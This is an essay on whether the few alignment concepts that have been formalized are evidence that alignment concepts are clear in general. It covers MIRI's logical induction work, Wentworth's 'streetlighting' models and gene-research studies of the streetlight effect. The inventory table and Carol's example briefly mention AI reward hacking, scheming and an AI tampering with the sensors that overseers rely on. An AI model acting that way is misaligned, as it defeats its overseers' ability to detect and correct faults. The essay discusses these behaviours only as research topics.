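# Selection effects in which AI alignment concepts get formalized

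## What it means to formalize an alignment concept, and why success is taken as a sign of clarity

AI alignment is research on how to make artificial intelligence systems do what their designers and users intend. Researchers mainly worry that highly capable systems will pursue some other goal, and that people will notice too late to correct them.

Much of the reasoning in AI alignment relies on informal concepts such as "agent", "optimization" and "corrigibility" (an AI system's disposition to accept and assist correction by its operators), which researchers use without an exact definition. Formalizing such a concept means giving it an exact mathematical definition that people can prove theorems about. Researchers have formalized a few alignment concepts, and observers often take these successes as a sign that the field's concepts are clear. A concept is clear, in this sense, if competent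 users apply it in the same way and get sensible results when they apply it to new cases.

One objection is that researchers may formalize only the tractable concepts, those on which they can make visible progress with the mathematics and effort now available. The list of successes would then suffer from a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases we see have been filtered by something related to the question. Even a long list of successes would be weak evidence about the concepts nobody has managed to define.

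### Agent foundations and deconfusion

Much of the formal work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six problem areas, each with its own supporting paper: corrigibility, idealized decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty, reliable reasoning for self-improving agents, realistic world-models, and value learning. In 2016 MIRI retitled the agenda to distinguish it from a second one it planned to pursue in parallel. The field took the name "agent foundations" from the new title, and the term now covers mathematical research on idealized agents generally. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* describes the aim as "developing the basic conceptual tools and theory" most likely to help engineers build beneficial systems later.

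A few years later, Nate Soares (2018) called the purpose of such work deconfusion, which means making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". The term comes from *2018 update our new research directions*, a post that several MIRI staff wrote together and Soares endorsed. His example is infinity. A ten-year-old, or the best mathematician of 1700, could ask how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides, and be unable to answer. At twenty, Soares no longer had this trouble because he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and others worked out after 1700, not because he was a better mathematician than the people of that time. In Cantor's theory, adding 8 to the size of the set of whole numbers gives the same size, and there is no general operation of subtraction for infinite sizes,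 so you can't subtract infinity from both sides to produce the paradox.

His other example comes from the history of physics. Michael Faraday had mostly correct intuitions about electromagnetism, but he could pass them on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read the notes and put their content into three lines of mathematics. Other people could then use the intuitions accurately, and the field began to build on them quickly.

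### A success worked through: logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) took on one item from the MIRI agenda, reasoning under logical uncertainty. Suppose a computer is about to print an answer. An observer may not know the answer because a coin toss that she did not see determined the input. This is empirical uncertainty, and only observation will remove it. Or she may know the program and the input but not have worked out the result, which might depend on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. This is logical uncertainty, and she can reduce it by thinking, without any new observation. Mathematicians face logical uncertainty all the time. When Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to put more trust in the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two), but they had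 no rule for how much more.

Standard probability theory does not account for uncertainty about logical claims, because it describes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of everything. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, because in logic any statement implies a true one. A perfect Bayesian reasoner must then be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before computing any digits of π.

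The formal definition treats probabilities as prices. Every sentence in a formal language has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives φ a probability of 50 percent on day *n* has to buy or sell φ-shares at 50 cents that day. Meanwhile, a slow "deductive process" issues theorems, much as mathematicians might submit machine-checked proofs to a database. A trader is a rule that takes the day and the price history and returns a set of buy and sell orders. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can produce its orders for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*.

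A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader can make unbounded profit by trading at its prices while risking only a bounded amount.

"Profit" needs care, since the deductive process may never settle some of the sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the trader's holdings in every world that still looks possible, meaning every assignment of true and false that is propositionally consistent with the theorems so far. Write $T_i(\mathbb{P})$ for the trades on day $i$ at the market's prices $\mathbb{P}$, and $D_n$ for the theorems available by day $n$. The trader exploits the market if the set

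$$\left\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\mathbb{P})\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ consistent with } D_n \right\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Take a market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader who buys one share a day. Until the proof arrives, the worst case is a loss of 50 cents for each day so far. Once it arrives, every share is worth a dollar in every remaining world, and the trader's gain grows by 50 cents a day without end. The market fails the criterion.

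The proof that logical inductors exist depends on traders' orders varying continuously with prices. For a sentence that amounts to "my price in this market is below 50 cents", a trader who bought at anything under 50 cents and sold at 50 or more would leave no stable price. If the trader's orders are continuous, it does nothing at some price between those where it buys and those where it sells. The proof combines more and more traders into one large trader and finds prices that this trader cannot exploit, which shows that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process.

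Two consequences show how strong the criterion is. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2 but takes an enormous time to run, and no general proof exists that it prints only these numbers. For each input *n*, the sentence "on input *n* the program prints 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write but very slow to verify. The price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* still tends to one dollar, however far the deductive process lags behind. If the price kept dipping a fixed amount below one dollar, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at a dip, wait for the proof and keep the profit, which the criterion forbids. The second consequence concerns facts with no pattern to exploit. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the probability of "the *n*th digit is a 7" tends to 10 percent, as most people would expect.

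Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had asked of good reasoning under logical uncertainty. They designed an algorithm to satisfy two of them, computability and approximate resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. Different authors had proposed some of those ten decades earlier: Hintikka on self-knowledge in 1962, Gaifman on coherence in 1964, and Savage on statistical patterns in 1967. The fact that so many separate intuitions follow from one condition is good evidence that they were about something real. The evidence is weaker than it first looks, though, because many of the properties hold only in the limit or with errors that may shrink very slowly.

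The algorithm lacks three of the other five properties. It is not efficient, it does not decide which questions deserve thought, and it fails a condition due to Gaifman, that belief in a universal claim should approach certainty as the reasoner sees all its instances. No computable method can satisfy that condition and also be coherent in the limit, so the informal notion, as researchers had stated it, included demands that contradict one another. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the last two properties, on reasoning from impossible premises and on old evidence for new theories, as interesting but unclear. They call their result a "partial solution".

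### From formalization to clarity

The inference examined here has two steps. The first is that a concept must have been clear if someone later formalized it. The second is that many such successes suggest the field's concepts are clear in general.

Nate Soares comes close to stating the first. He observes that a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sane probabilities to mathematical facts, and that people can now write down logical induction. He calls the paper "an artifact witnessing that deconfusion". He also lists other achievements, including early statements of the corrigibility problem, timeless decision theory and its successors, and a result on cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and offers this history as one reason to expect further progress. But he does not take the second step. In the same post he admits that he would have to be careful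 to avoid nonsense if anyone pressed him on what "optimization" or "aiming" means, and that researchers do not yet know how to name the alignment problem precisely. Readers can still draw the general conclusion from the list themselves, and it matters in practice, since a grant to MIRI followed logical induction.

A serious defence of inferring clarity from successful formalization starts with what deconfusion is. Someone who has completely resolved her confusion about a concept knows which cases fall under it, which do not, and why. Nothing should then prevent her from writing it down as a mathematical model or a computer program, so a fully deconfused concept has a natural formalization almost by definition. Formalizing a concept also tests understanding, because people often discover that they did not understand something only when they try to write the program. On this view, even a formalism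 with no practical use was worth producing if it exposed a gap in understanding or confirmed that none remained.

Much of this is right, but it doesn't show that a concept must be clear if it has been formalized. Even if every clear concept can be defined exactly, someone can also write down a precise definition that resembles a confused one. Inferring clarity from a formalism also requires that people who used the informal concept recognize what they meant in it. They can only judge this case by case, and counting theorems can't replace that judgment. For logical induction, the judgment is favourable but partial, as its inventors acknowledge.

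Formalizing a concept can also be what makes it clear, so success doesn't show that the concept "must have been clear" beforehand. Infinity was not a clear concept in 1700, and the mathematics made it clear. Nate Soares himself says that intuitions get corrected as they are turned into a formal theory. A good formalization is therefore better evidence about the concept people have afterwards than about the one they started with. This matters because the concepts that have not yet been formally defined are all still in the earlier state.

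The defence also gives a reason not to rely on a list of successes. If a fully clear concept always has a natural formalization, then a long and competent attempt that fails is a reason to suspect that the concept is not yet clear, and a list of successes leaves out that evidence. How strongly the successes indicate clarity depends on how often unclear concepts would also have been formalized successfully, which has to be answered with numbers.

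### The streetlight and the park

The standard illustration of searching where it is convenient is a joke about a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight. A policeman helps him look, then asks whether he is sure he lost them there. The man replies that he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is. Versions of the joke go back at least to the 1920s. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan applied it to scientific method in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), where he named the habit the principle of the drunkard's search and complained that it spoiled much work in the behavioral sciences.

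Kaplan was also criticizing the logic of science, which is closer to the present subject. He had trained as a logical positivist and had come to think that philosophers spent their effort on neat reconstructions of scientific reasoning, with examples like "all crows are black", that were far from what scientists actually did. A formal reconstruction could be admirable in itself and still explain little about how scientists reasoned in practice.

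The streetlight effect is searching where it is easy to look instead of where the thing sought is likely to be. This is often a defensible strategy, because a search in total darkness may find nothing. Noam Chomsky has compared science in general to this kind of search, adding that science has no other choice. A researcher who starts with tractable concepts may also learn techniques that later work on harder ones.

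Someone can approve of starting with tractable concepts and still refuse to judge the remaining concepts by the ones that got formalized. Suppose the man under the lamp finds a few coins, notices that every one was easy to see, and concludes that visibility in the park must be excellent. His search may have been sensible, but his conclusion is worthless because the lamp that helped him find the coins also made them easy to see.

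Selection effects arise at three points in alignment research. Researchers choose which concepts to try to formalize, and they have reason to prefer those that promise visible progress. When a concept proves hard, they may formalize a narrower or simpler version, often under the same name. When an attempt fails, they may never write it up, so outsiders see mainly the attempts that worked.

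## How tractability decides which concepts are attempted

### Criteria that research groups publish

Research groups often publish their reasons for choosing topics, so part of the selection is on record. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, the first version of MIRI's agenda, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain how they picked their six topics. They call a topic tractable if it contains "concrete open problems, where progress could be made immediately". They add that aligning a real smarter-than-human system will take much other work, most of which is difficult or impossible to begin until someone has a working design.

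MIRI's other conditions for including a topic in its agenda have little to do with ease. MIRI wants uncrowded topics, so it leaves out program verification (proving mathematically that software meets its specification), which it considers crucial but which many people already study. It wants focused topics, which help with building aligned systems in particular and not just intelligent ones. It also wants topics that people cannot safely leave to later AI systems. Corrigibility meets this condition because nobody could trust a manipulative system to work out how to make itself correctable, whereas computer vision can wait because a capable system would have reason to improve its own vision. A concept's absence from the agenda therefore doesn't show that MIRI found it intractable.

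MIRI's research agenda has the most problems in the area where Soares and Fallenstein saw the most tractable questions. They divide alignment into three challenges: designing an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, making it tolerate its designers' mistakes, and giving it good goals. They say the first raises the most tractable questions. The revised version lists fourteen "technical problems", eight about reliable agents, three about tolerating mistakes and three about good goals. MIRI labels one further question, what someone ought to do when she is uncertain what she ought to do, a "philosophical problem", and comments that problems in this area still belong largely to philosophy.

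Logical uncertainty was one of the topics on reliable agents, and in 2016 MIRI announced "a major breakthrough" on it, the work on logical induction. MIRI had picked a topic with plenty of usable mathematics. As it notes, mathematicians had studied probabilities for logical sentences since at least 1955. But MIRI also wrote that it was not yet clear which properties such probabilities should or could have.

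One group's choice of topics can shape what other researchers work on. MIRI hoped that the "tractable open problems" in its papers would guide researchers who were eager to start early work on alignment. A newcomer who followed this guidance would have started from a list that MIRI had already filtered for tractability.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical alignment research, filters at a different point, when it evaluates proposed solutions. Its researchers reject a training method if they can think of any plausible story in which it eventually breaks down, so they can discard most proposals without running experiments. ARC admits that this may miss methods that work only because real machine-learning systems have some helpful structure. When a method fails the test, ARC keeps the problem, however hard it is. Tractability affects when ARC would move on,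 since it expects to stay with similar theoretical problems until it grows enough to branch out or becomes "more pessimistic about tractability".

ARC's current programme tries to formalize explanations of what a neural network does, so that researchers can recognize when a new input may make it behave abnormally. Philosophers have long argued about what counts as an explanation, so ARC could not simply adopt a settled definition. Its programme is some evidence against the claim that theorists attempt only what looks easy. It also shows why it matters when a group screens topics for tractability. If the group screens them before starting, it never attempts the intractable ones, whereas screening after a few years of work leaves an attempt that other people can learn from if the group writes it up.

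### Alice, Bob and their funders

A field can also drift toward tractable topics without anyone intending it. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) gives two explanations of how this happens. He assumes that most alignment researchers are "streetlighting", which he defines as working on easy problems instead of plausible bottlenecks to human survival, and says he will not try to persuade readers who doubt this. His post is therefore useful for explaining how the drift happens, but it offers little evidence about how common the problem is.

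In his selection model, two new researchers, Alice and Bob, finish computer science degrees and join a training programme or get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check the truth. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.

After a few months Alice understands much better why her problem is hard. She correctly concludes that she has no traction on it, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on, and his funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has done nothing about any real bottleneck, but his progress is easy to measure, while his effect on humanity's survival is very hard to.

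Alice might instead have persisted until she burned out, or until funders correctly saw that she had no outputs and stopped funding her. In every case, she stops working on the problem. This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest, and Alice leaves because she has understood something.

A made-up example shows how fast such a process can work. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Each year, 80 percent of those on hard problems leave, compared with 20 percent of those on easy ones. After two years, 2 people are left on hard problems and 32 on easy ones, so about 94 percent of those who remain work on easy problems, even though the original group was evenly split.

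The calculation doesn't include how much either type of problem matters, so its result would be the same if the easy problems were the important ones. Wentworth accepts this, noting that under his model it is "totally possible that the easy things are the right things to focus on". The model does imply that a topic's popularity is little evidence of its importance. Someone who thinks that debate is valuable and eliciting latent knowledge is hopeless can reject his examples and still accept the mechanism.

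Wentworth adds a case in which an employer selects the concepts. The head of an AI company wants to win the race to build advanced AI and also needs a safety strategy. He meets two safety thinkers. In the first thinker's model, alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The second thinker's model, read generously, might sometimes permit racing. The company adopts a version of the second model, altered to favor racing even more. If this happens, the concepts in the more convenient theory will get staff and money whether or not they are clearer. The case is hypothetical, though the characters' first names seem to allude to real people.

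### Flinching away from a hard problem

Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, because he sees newcomers turn toward easy problems before any funder has judged them. His third character, Carol, is also interested in eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody could detect that anything was wrong, so the usual cycle of finding and fixing faults would fail. Carol briefly wonders whether she could approach the problem without relying on accurate sensors. According to Wentworth, this is the first time she thinks about the core of the problem.

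The researcher sees nowhere to start on the hard problem, and within seconds she reflexively goes back to an easier one. She may justify this afterwards by adding a simplifying assumption and claiming that the problem is impossible without it. She may also say that the easier version will give useful marginal progress, or that her work will help with near-term systems that can then solve the hard part. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she never asks whether the easy problem leads to the hard one, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

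The flinching model is a weaker explanation than the selection model. The selection model requires only differences in who stays and who leaves, which someone could check with records of grants and career moves. The flinching model depends on what goes on in a researcher's head during a few seconds, and Wentworth treats the reasons she gives later as rationalizations. But a researcher who had carefully decided to start with a simpler case would give the same reasons. A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* objected to this style of argument as "armchair psychologizing".

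Wentworth mentions a workshop where people tried to plan complete solutions to puzzle-game levels before making a move, and participants apparently added unjustified simplifying assumptions very reliably. This suggests that the habit is real, but it doesn't show how much of alignment research comes from it.

### Do the explanations fit theorists?

Wentworth was writing about the field at large, but he largely exempted the theorists whose work matters most for formalization. Most people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, did not seem to him likely to avoid the hard problems, because they could see ways to approach them. Selection wasn't removing them either, because many were making progress. He attributes this to their technical background, and thinks that making progress takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, with or without the degree. He adds that some people who aren't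 theorists also make progress.

The exemption for theorists is questionable because, on this account, they stay for the same reason Bob does, which is that they make progress. Wentworth would answer that they are progressing on the right problems. That may be true, but it has to be judged from the content of their work, not from the fact that they have stayed in the field. A theorist who proves theorems about a toy version of a concept has tangible outputs, as Bob does, while one who spends three years failing to define the full concept is in Alice's position.

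A broad technical education may also push theorists toward particular concepts. Someone who knows a lot of information theory will see how to start on a concept that resembles an information theory problem. If this is how theorists make progress, they will first attempt concepts close to existing mathematics, even if they are all very able and none of them avoid hard problems.

The flinching model is especially hard to apply to theorists, because the first of Carol's rationalizations, adding a simplifying assumption, is also how mathematicians normally work. They solve a special case, learn from it and then try to remove the assumption. An observer can tell whether a theorist was avoiding the hard problem only by watching whether she later returns to it.

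### An inventory of concepts

If theorists attempt the concepts closest to existing mathematics, the concepts with exact definitions should be those that could borrow an existing formal framework. The table below lists fourteen concepts that alignment researchers use, classified by the author.

"Defined" means someone has stated an exact definition meant to cover the concept in general and has proved results about it, though the definition may be a bad one. "Partly" means exact definitions cover only some cases or ingredients. "Undefined" means researchers rely on verbal descriptions or practical tests, and no exact definition is in common use. A concept still counts as undefined if few people have noticed a 2025 or 2026 attempt to define it.

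| Concept | Status | Mathematics borrowed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty: doubt about facts that follow from what one already knows | Defined | Computability theory, betting, fixed-point theorems | Efficient reasoning |
| Reward hacking: scoring well on the stated reward while doing worse at the real aim | Defined | Markov decision processes | Where the "true" reward comes from |
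| Deception: intentionally causing a false belief | Defined | Causal models of games | How to identify beliefs in a real system |
| Intention: acting in order to bring something about | Defined | Causal models, utility theory | Agents without stable preferences |
| Agency: what makes a system an agent and not a mere object | Defined | Causal models | Dependence on the choice of variables |
| Goal-directedness: how far a system's behaviour serves a goal | Defined | Causal models, maximum-entropy methods | Goals about things outside the model |
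| Natural abstractions: concepts that many different minds would arrive at | Partly | Information theory, graphical models | Whether everyday concepts qualify |
| Mesa-optimization: a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach an objective | Partly | Optimization theory | A general test for internal search |
| Manipulation: influencing people in illegitimate ways | Partly | Causal models, game theory | What counts as legitimate influence |
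| Human values: what people want, or would want on reflection | Partly | Utility theory, inverse reinforcement learning | Values that fit no fixed reward function |
| Scheming: hiding one's aims in order to gain power later | Undefined | No standard framework | Researchers rely on staged tests |
| Situational awareness: a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running | Undefined | No standard framework | Researchers rely on test questions |
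| Philosophical competence: the ability to make progress on philosophical questions | Undefined | No standard framework | No agreed measure of success |
| Gradual disempowerment: people's slow loss of influence as AI takes over their roles | Undefined | Parts of economics | No agreed measure of influence |

The table leaves out corrigibility and power-seeking, because most exact definitions of them cover a narrower version of the concept.

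All six definitions use mathematics that existed before anyone applied it to alignment. The definitions of deception, intention, agency and goal-directedness all use causal models. A causal model represents a situation as a network of variables in which some influence others, and it lets a researcher work out what would change if she intervened on one of them. Once someone had set up this framework for agents, it became feasible to define several concepts. Because these four definitions share the framework and most of its assumptions, they are not independent evidence that alignment concepts are clear.

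The pattern also counts against a crude version of the streetlight objection, that researchers formalize only easy concepts. Philosophers have disagreed about intention and deception for centuries, yet researchers have tried to formalize both. Tractability depended less on how deep a concept seemed than on whether someone already had a suitable formalism. A concept's tractability can also change. Work on natural abstractions, Wentworth's own research topic, advanced in 2025, when he and David Lorell proved conditions under which one reasoner can translate her hidden variables into those of another who makes the same predictions. The result is exact, but it leaves open which everyday concepts meet the conditions.

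Age explains some of the gaps. Researchers introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" only in 2025, while mathematicians had worked on probabilities for logical sentences for about sixty years before logical induction. A new concept may lack a definition only because people have had little time to work on one. The table also groups concepts that nobody has seriously tried to formalize with concepts that people tried to formalize and dropped, because outsiders can't tell the two apart.

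The table also cannot prove that tractability determined which concepts were attempted. If we call a concept tractable because someone formalized it, the claim becomes true by definition. A fair test needs judgments of tractability made before the attempts, and few exist. The 2014 agenda supplies two. MIRI treated logical uncertainty as tractable, and it received a definition within two years. MIRI described operators' intentions as a "complex, vague, fuzzy, context-dependent notion", and people's values are still only partly defined in exact terms. Both cases fit the hypothesis, but two is a small sample, and MIRI's judgment also directed its own effort, which helped make its forecast come true.

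### Why it can be right to start under the light

Many researchers would accept most of this and see nothing wrong with it. One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* answered that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability", while agreeing that streetlighting is sometimes a problem. The reviewer also cited Leo Gao's point that in many fields most work is predictably poor while a few people still do good work, and thought Wentworth was holding alignment to an unusually high standard.

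A more favourable reviewer found the flinching model insightful but doubted that researchers must confront the main problem directly. The reviewer argued that people with good taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity, and that alignment should seek deep scientific understanding as well as solutions to a given problem. This reply doesn't depend on tractability, because it would also justify a theorist working for years on a hard and fascinating concept without results.

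The mathematics of search makes the argument about tractability precise. Suppose an object is in one of several places. For place $i$, let $p_i$ be the current probability that the object is there, $q_i$ the probability that one look will reveal it if it is there, and $c_i$ the cost of a look. To minimize the expected cost of finding the object, look next wherever

$$\frac{p_i\,q_i}{c_i}$$

is highest. After each failed look, update the probabilities and compare again.

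To see why, compare looking in place A and then B with looking in B and then A. If the searcher starts with A, she pays $c_A$ for certain, and she pays $c_B$ only if the look in A fails. The expected cost is

$$c_A + (1 - p_A q_A)\,c_B .$$

Starting with B has an average cost of $c_B + (1 - p_B q_B)\,c_A$. Both orders have the same chance of finding the object in two looks, so only the average cost matters. Starting with A has the lower average cost exactly when $p_A q_A / c_A > p_B q_B / c_B$.

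We can apply the rule to the man looking for his keys, assuming that each look takes the same effort. He thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the keys are under the lamp, where he would notice them 90 percent of the time, and an 80 percent chance that they are in the dark park, where he would notice them only 10 percent of the time. The index is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the lamp and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the park, so he should start under the lamp, even though he thinks the keys are four times as likely to be in the park.

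Suppose he looks under the lamp once and finds nothing. The chance that the keys are there falls from 20 percent to about 2.4 percent, because he would probably have seen them. The index is now about 0.02 for the lamp and about 0.10 for the park, so he should go to the park. With these numbers, checking under the lamp again becomes worthwhile only after fifteen failed searches of the park.

The reviewer is right that a sensible searcher may begin where the light is good. But whether she should also depends on $p$, the chance that the keys are there, and Wentworth and the reviewer disagree about $p$. With the visibilities in the example, she should look under the lamp first only if $p$ is above 10 percent. Someone who thinks $p$ is close to zero, as Wentworth does for most current work, can accept the rule and still go straight to the park.

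Tractability covers only $q$ and $c$, so a full defence of a research topic also needs an argument that the topic matters. Soares and Fallenstein made that argument with an example from chess, in answer to readers who might ask why the agenda was not mainly about restraining AI systems or teaching them values. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which searches the tree of possible moves and backtracks. No chess program searches the whole tree, but Soares and Fallenstein think it would be very difficult to design a reliable one without that idea. They expect idealized theories of reasoning and decision to play the same role for alignment. This is a reasonable argument for a higher $p$, but it rests on an analogy that more theorems about idealized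 reasoners would not make any closer.

The search rule also assumes that finding one object is enough. Alignment may need several concepts together, in which case a good theory of reasoning is of little use without an adequate account of human values. If a single failure would make the whole plan fail, and researchers would drop the plan once they knew of it, they should usually start with the part that is most likely to fail for a given amount of effort. Otherwise they may spend years on the parts that succeed before discovering that the plan cannot work. This is a strong reason to attempt some hard concepts early, though it is weaker if each definition is useful alone or if work on easy concepts produces the mathematics that the hard ones need. In the example, raising the chance of seeing the keys in the park from 10 to 30 percent would give the park an index of 0.24 and make it the right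 place to start.

Some groups do shift to other problems. ARC says it may leave its theoretical problems if it becomes more pessimistic about them, which is roughly what the rule recommends after repeated failures. MIRI decided to spend about half its time on its second agenda, on machine-learning systems, but it did so after a success and with a larger team, not because the old agenda had failed.

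Searching under the lamp first works for a man who has lost his keys because he can tell when he hasn't found them. A researcher who starts with the most tractable concepts often can't tell when he has failed. He gets a toy result, which may be interesting and correct without being what the field was looking for. If he and his funders count it as a success, they never lower their estimate that the answer lies among the tractable concepts, and he has no reason to try others.

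## What studies of other sciences show about tractability and choice of topic

Alignment theory is too small and too young for there to be good statistics on how its researchers choose topics. Other sciences have thousands of topics and decades of publications, and in a few of them people have measured how much convenience influences what scientists study.

### Human genes

Genes are a good test of how scientists choose topics because biologists have a nearly complete list of them. Humans have over 19,000 protein-coding genes, but most research concentrates on a small minority. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues tried to predict how many publications each gene had from its physical, chemical and biological properties alone. They gathered 430 properties for each of 12,948 genes, trained a model on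 90 percent of the genes and used it to predict the publication counts of the rest.

The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the real counts. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists put the genes in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.) A model with only 15 of the properties did almost as well, at 0.61. Biologists had already suspected that all 15 affect how easily they can study a gene with traditional methods. The properties include the gene's length, how abundant its RNA is in various tissues, and how strongly its protein repels water.

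Known medical importance was a weaker predictor. Stoeger and colleagues also estimated how much the US National Institutes of Health had spent on each gene. A model using the genes' properties, and the dates when scientists first reported related genes in other species, predicted this spending with a correlation of 0.70. Known links between genes and diseases alone gave a correlation of 0.43, and adding 3,176 features on these links to the first model raised its correlation only to 0.73.

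This comparison doesn't cleanly separate ease from importance. One of the 15 properties is how well people tolerate mutations that disable the gene, and a gene people can hardly do without is probably important. But known disease links come from past research, so well-studied genes tend to have more of them, and even 0.43 may overstate how closely funding follows real importance. Biologists clearly don't ignore importance. The most-studied genes are about three to five times more likely to show genetic signs of it, but they get about 13 times as much attention as the least-studied genes.

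Early convenience also had lasting effects. The 16 percent of genes that scientists had reported by 1991 still accounted for 49 percent of the literature in 2015, while 27 percent of genes had never received a full publication's worth of attention. Biologists already had data that could help them plan experiments on 83 percent of these neglected genes, so the original obstacles no longer explained the neglect.

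In a follow-up study, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) located the point at which biologists drop the neglected genes. They looked at experiments that test large numbers of genes at once. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes showed a significant change in at least one experiment, but the titles and abstracts named only 161 of them. The number was bound to drop, since a title has room for few genes and nearly every gene will change in at least one of so many experiments, but the 161 were also much better studied than the 18,295 as a whole. Among the yes-or-no factors they tested, the best predictor of which of these genes got named was whether a shared catalogue offered a plasmid (a ready-made ring of DNA that laboratories use to work with a gene) for it.

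The same habit appeared in early COVID-19 research. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that scientists ignored genes that genome-wide data had linked to COVID-19 unless those genes were already well studied, although it was too early to say which genes mattered. Some unevenness may be better justified. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* reports that genes linked to cancer, inflammatory and cardiovascular diseases get far more publications than genes linked to congenital or mitochondrial disorders. Part of that gap could reflect how common each disease is.

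### Why a middling result can stop a search

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) argues from a model, a laboratory experiment and genetics data that a group can stop exploring even when every member reasons correctly. Habit is therefore only one possible reason that gene researchers keep to familiar genes. The study is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

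In the experiment, 180 participants played in groups of five. Each group faced five mountains, and each mountain hid a topaz (60 percent likely), a ruby (20 percent) or a diamond (20 percent). In one version a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. The players took turns choosing a mountain. After everyone had chosen, they all saw what the chosen mountains contained and chose again, with the gems in the same places. Players earned the value of both their choices, and those who picked the same mountain each received its full value. In some rounds the experimenters revealed one gem at the start.

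A numerical example from the model shows why revealing a ruby can do harm. A topaz is worth 0, a ruby 6 and a diamond 15, with probabilities of 70, 10 and 20 percent, so an unknown mountain is worth 3.6 on average. If everyone can see a ruby, a player who takes it in both periods earns 12. A player who explores alone expects 3.6 in the first period. In the second, she takes the diamond if she found one and otherwise returns to the ruby, which is worth 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8 on average. Her expected total is 11.4, so she and every other player do better to stay with the ruby.

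With no gem revealed, the five players have no reason to prefer any mountain, so they spread out and see all five. The chance that they find at least one diamond is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, and each player's expected total is about 14.6. Showing them the ruby lowers the expected total to 12 and the chance of finding a diamond to zero.

A player who explored alone would lose 0.6, while the information she found would give each of the other four an expected gain of 1.8. If the players could agree that one would take the ruby while four explored, they would average about 15.4 each, more than they get without knowing about the ruby. Knowing about it therefore harms them only because they cannot make such an agreement.

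The participants behaved much as the model predicts. In rounds that contained a diamond, revealing a ruby cut the group's chance of finding the diamond by 56 percentage points, compared with rounds where players started with no information. Exploration of the hidden mountains fell by 39 points. Revealing a topaz had no significant effect. Revealing a ruby lowered earnings by only about 5 percent, because everyone still collected rubies, so judging these groups by their earnings would have missed most of the damage. Competition reduced the loss of discoveries. When only the first three players to choose a mountain in each period could earn anything from it, the loss shrank to about 24 points, with weak statistical support, and when only the first player could, it disappeared.

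Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of diseases. They used a database that scores the evidence for each link between a gene and a disease, and classed links as low, medium or high value by score. Diseases whose best known link by 2000 was of medium value were 10.5 percentage points less likely to get a high-value discovery than diseases with only low-value links. A medium-value find was also associated with a delay of 1.7 years. (These are the full-sample estimates in the 2025 revision, whose summary gives larger ones of 16 points and nearly three years.) The reduction in likelihood was 16.5 points for diseases that few scientists studied, and there was no significant reduction for diseases that many studied.

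A moderately promising early lead can delay the discovery of a disease's cause. In 1982, researchers studying Tangier disease, which causes extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol, found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1. They concentrated on that gene and did not identify the real cause, ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, produced only weak leads, so researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

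The genetic data are less convincing than the experiment. Some diseases may have no high-value gene to find, in which case staying with a medium one loses nothing. Hoelzemann and colleagues checked this by looking only at diseases for which someone eventually found a high-value gene, and the delay remained. To isolate the effect of early finds that came from convenience, they used the overlap between human and mouse genes, since a gene that mice share is cheaper to study. This produced a much larger estimate, a loss of 60 points, but the comparison group included diseases that already had their breakthrough, so the figure is a poor guide to the size of the streetlight effect. The database's scores also depend partly on how many sources support a link, so attention can raise a gene's apparent value.

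### What familiar and new topics earn

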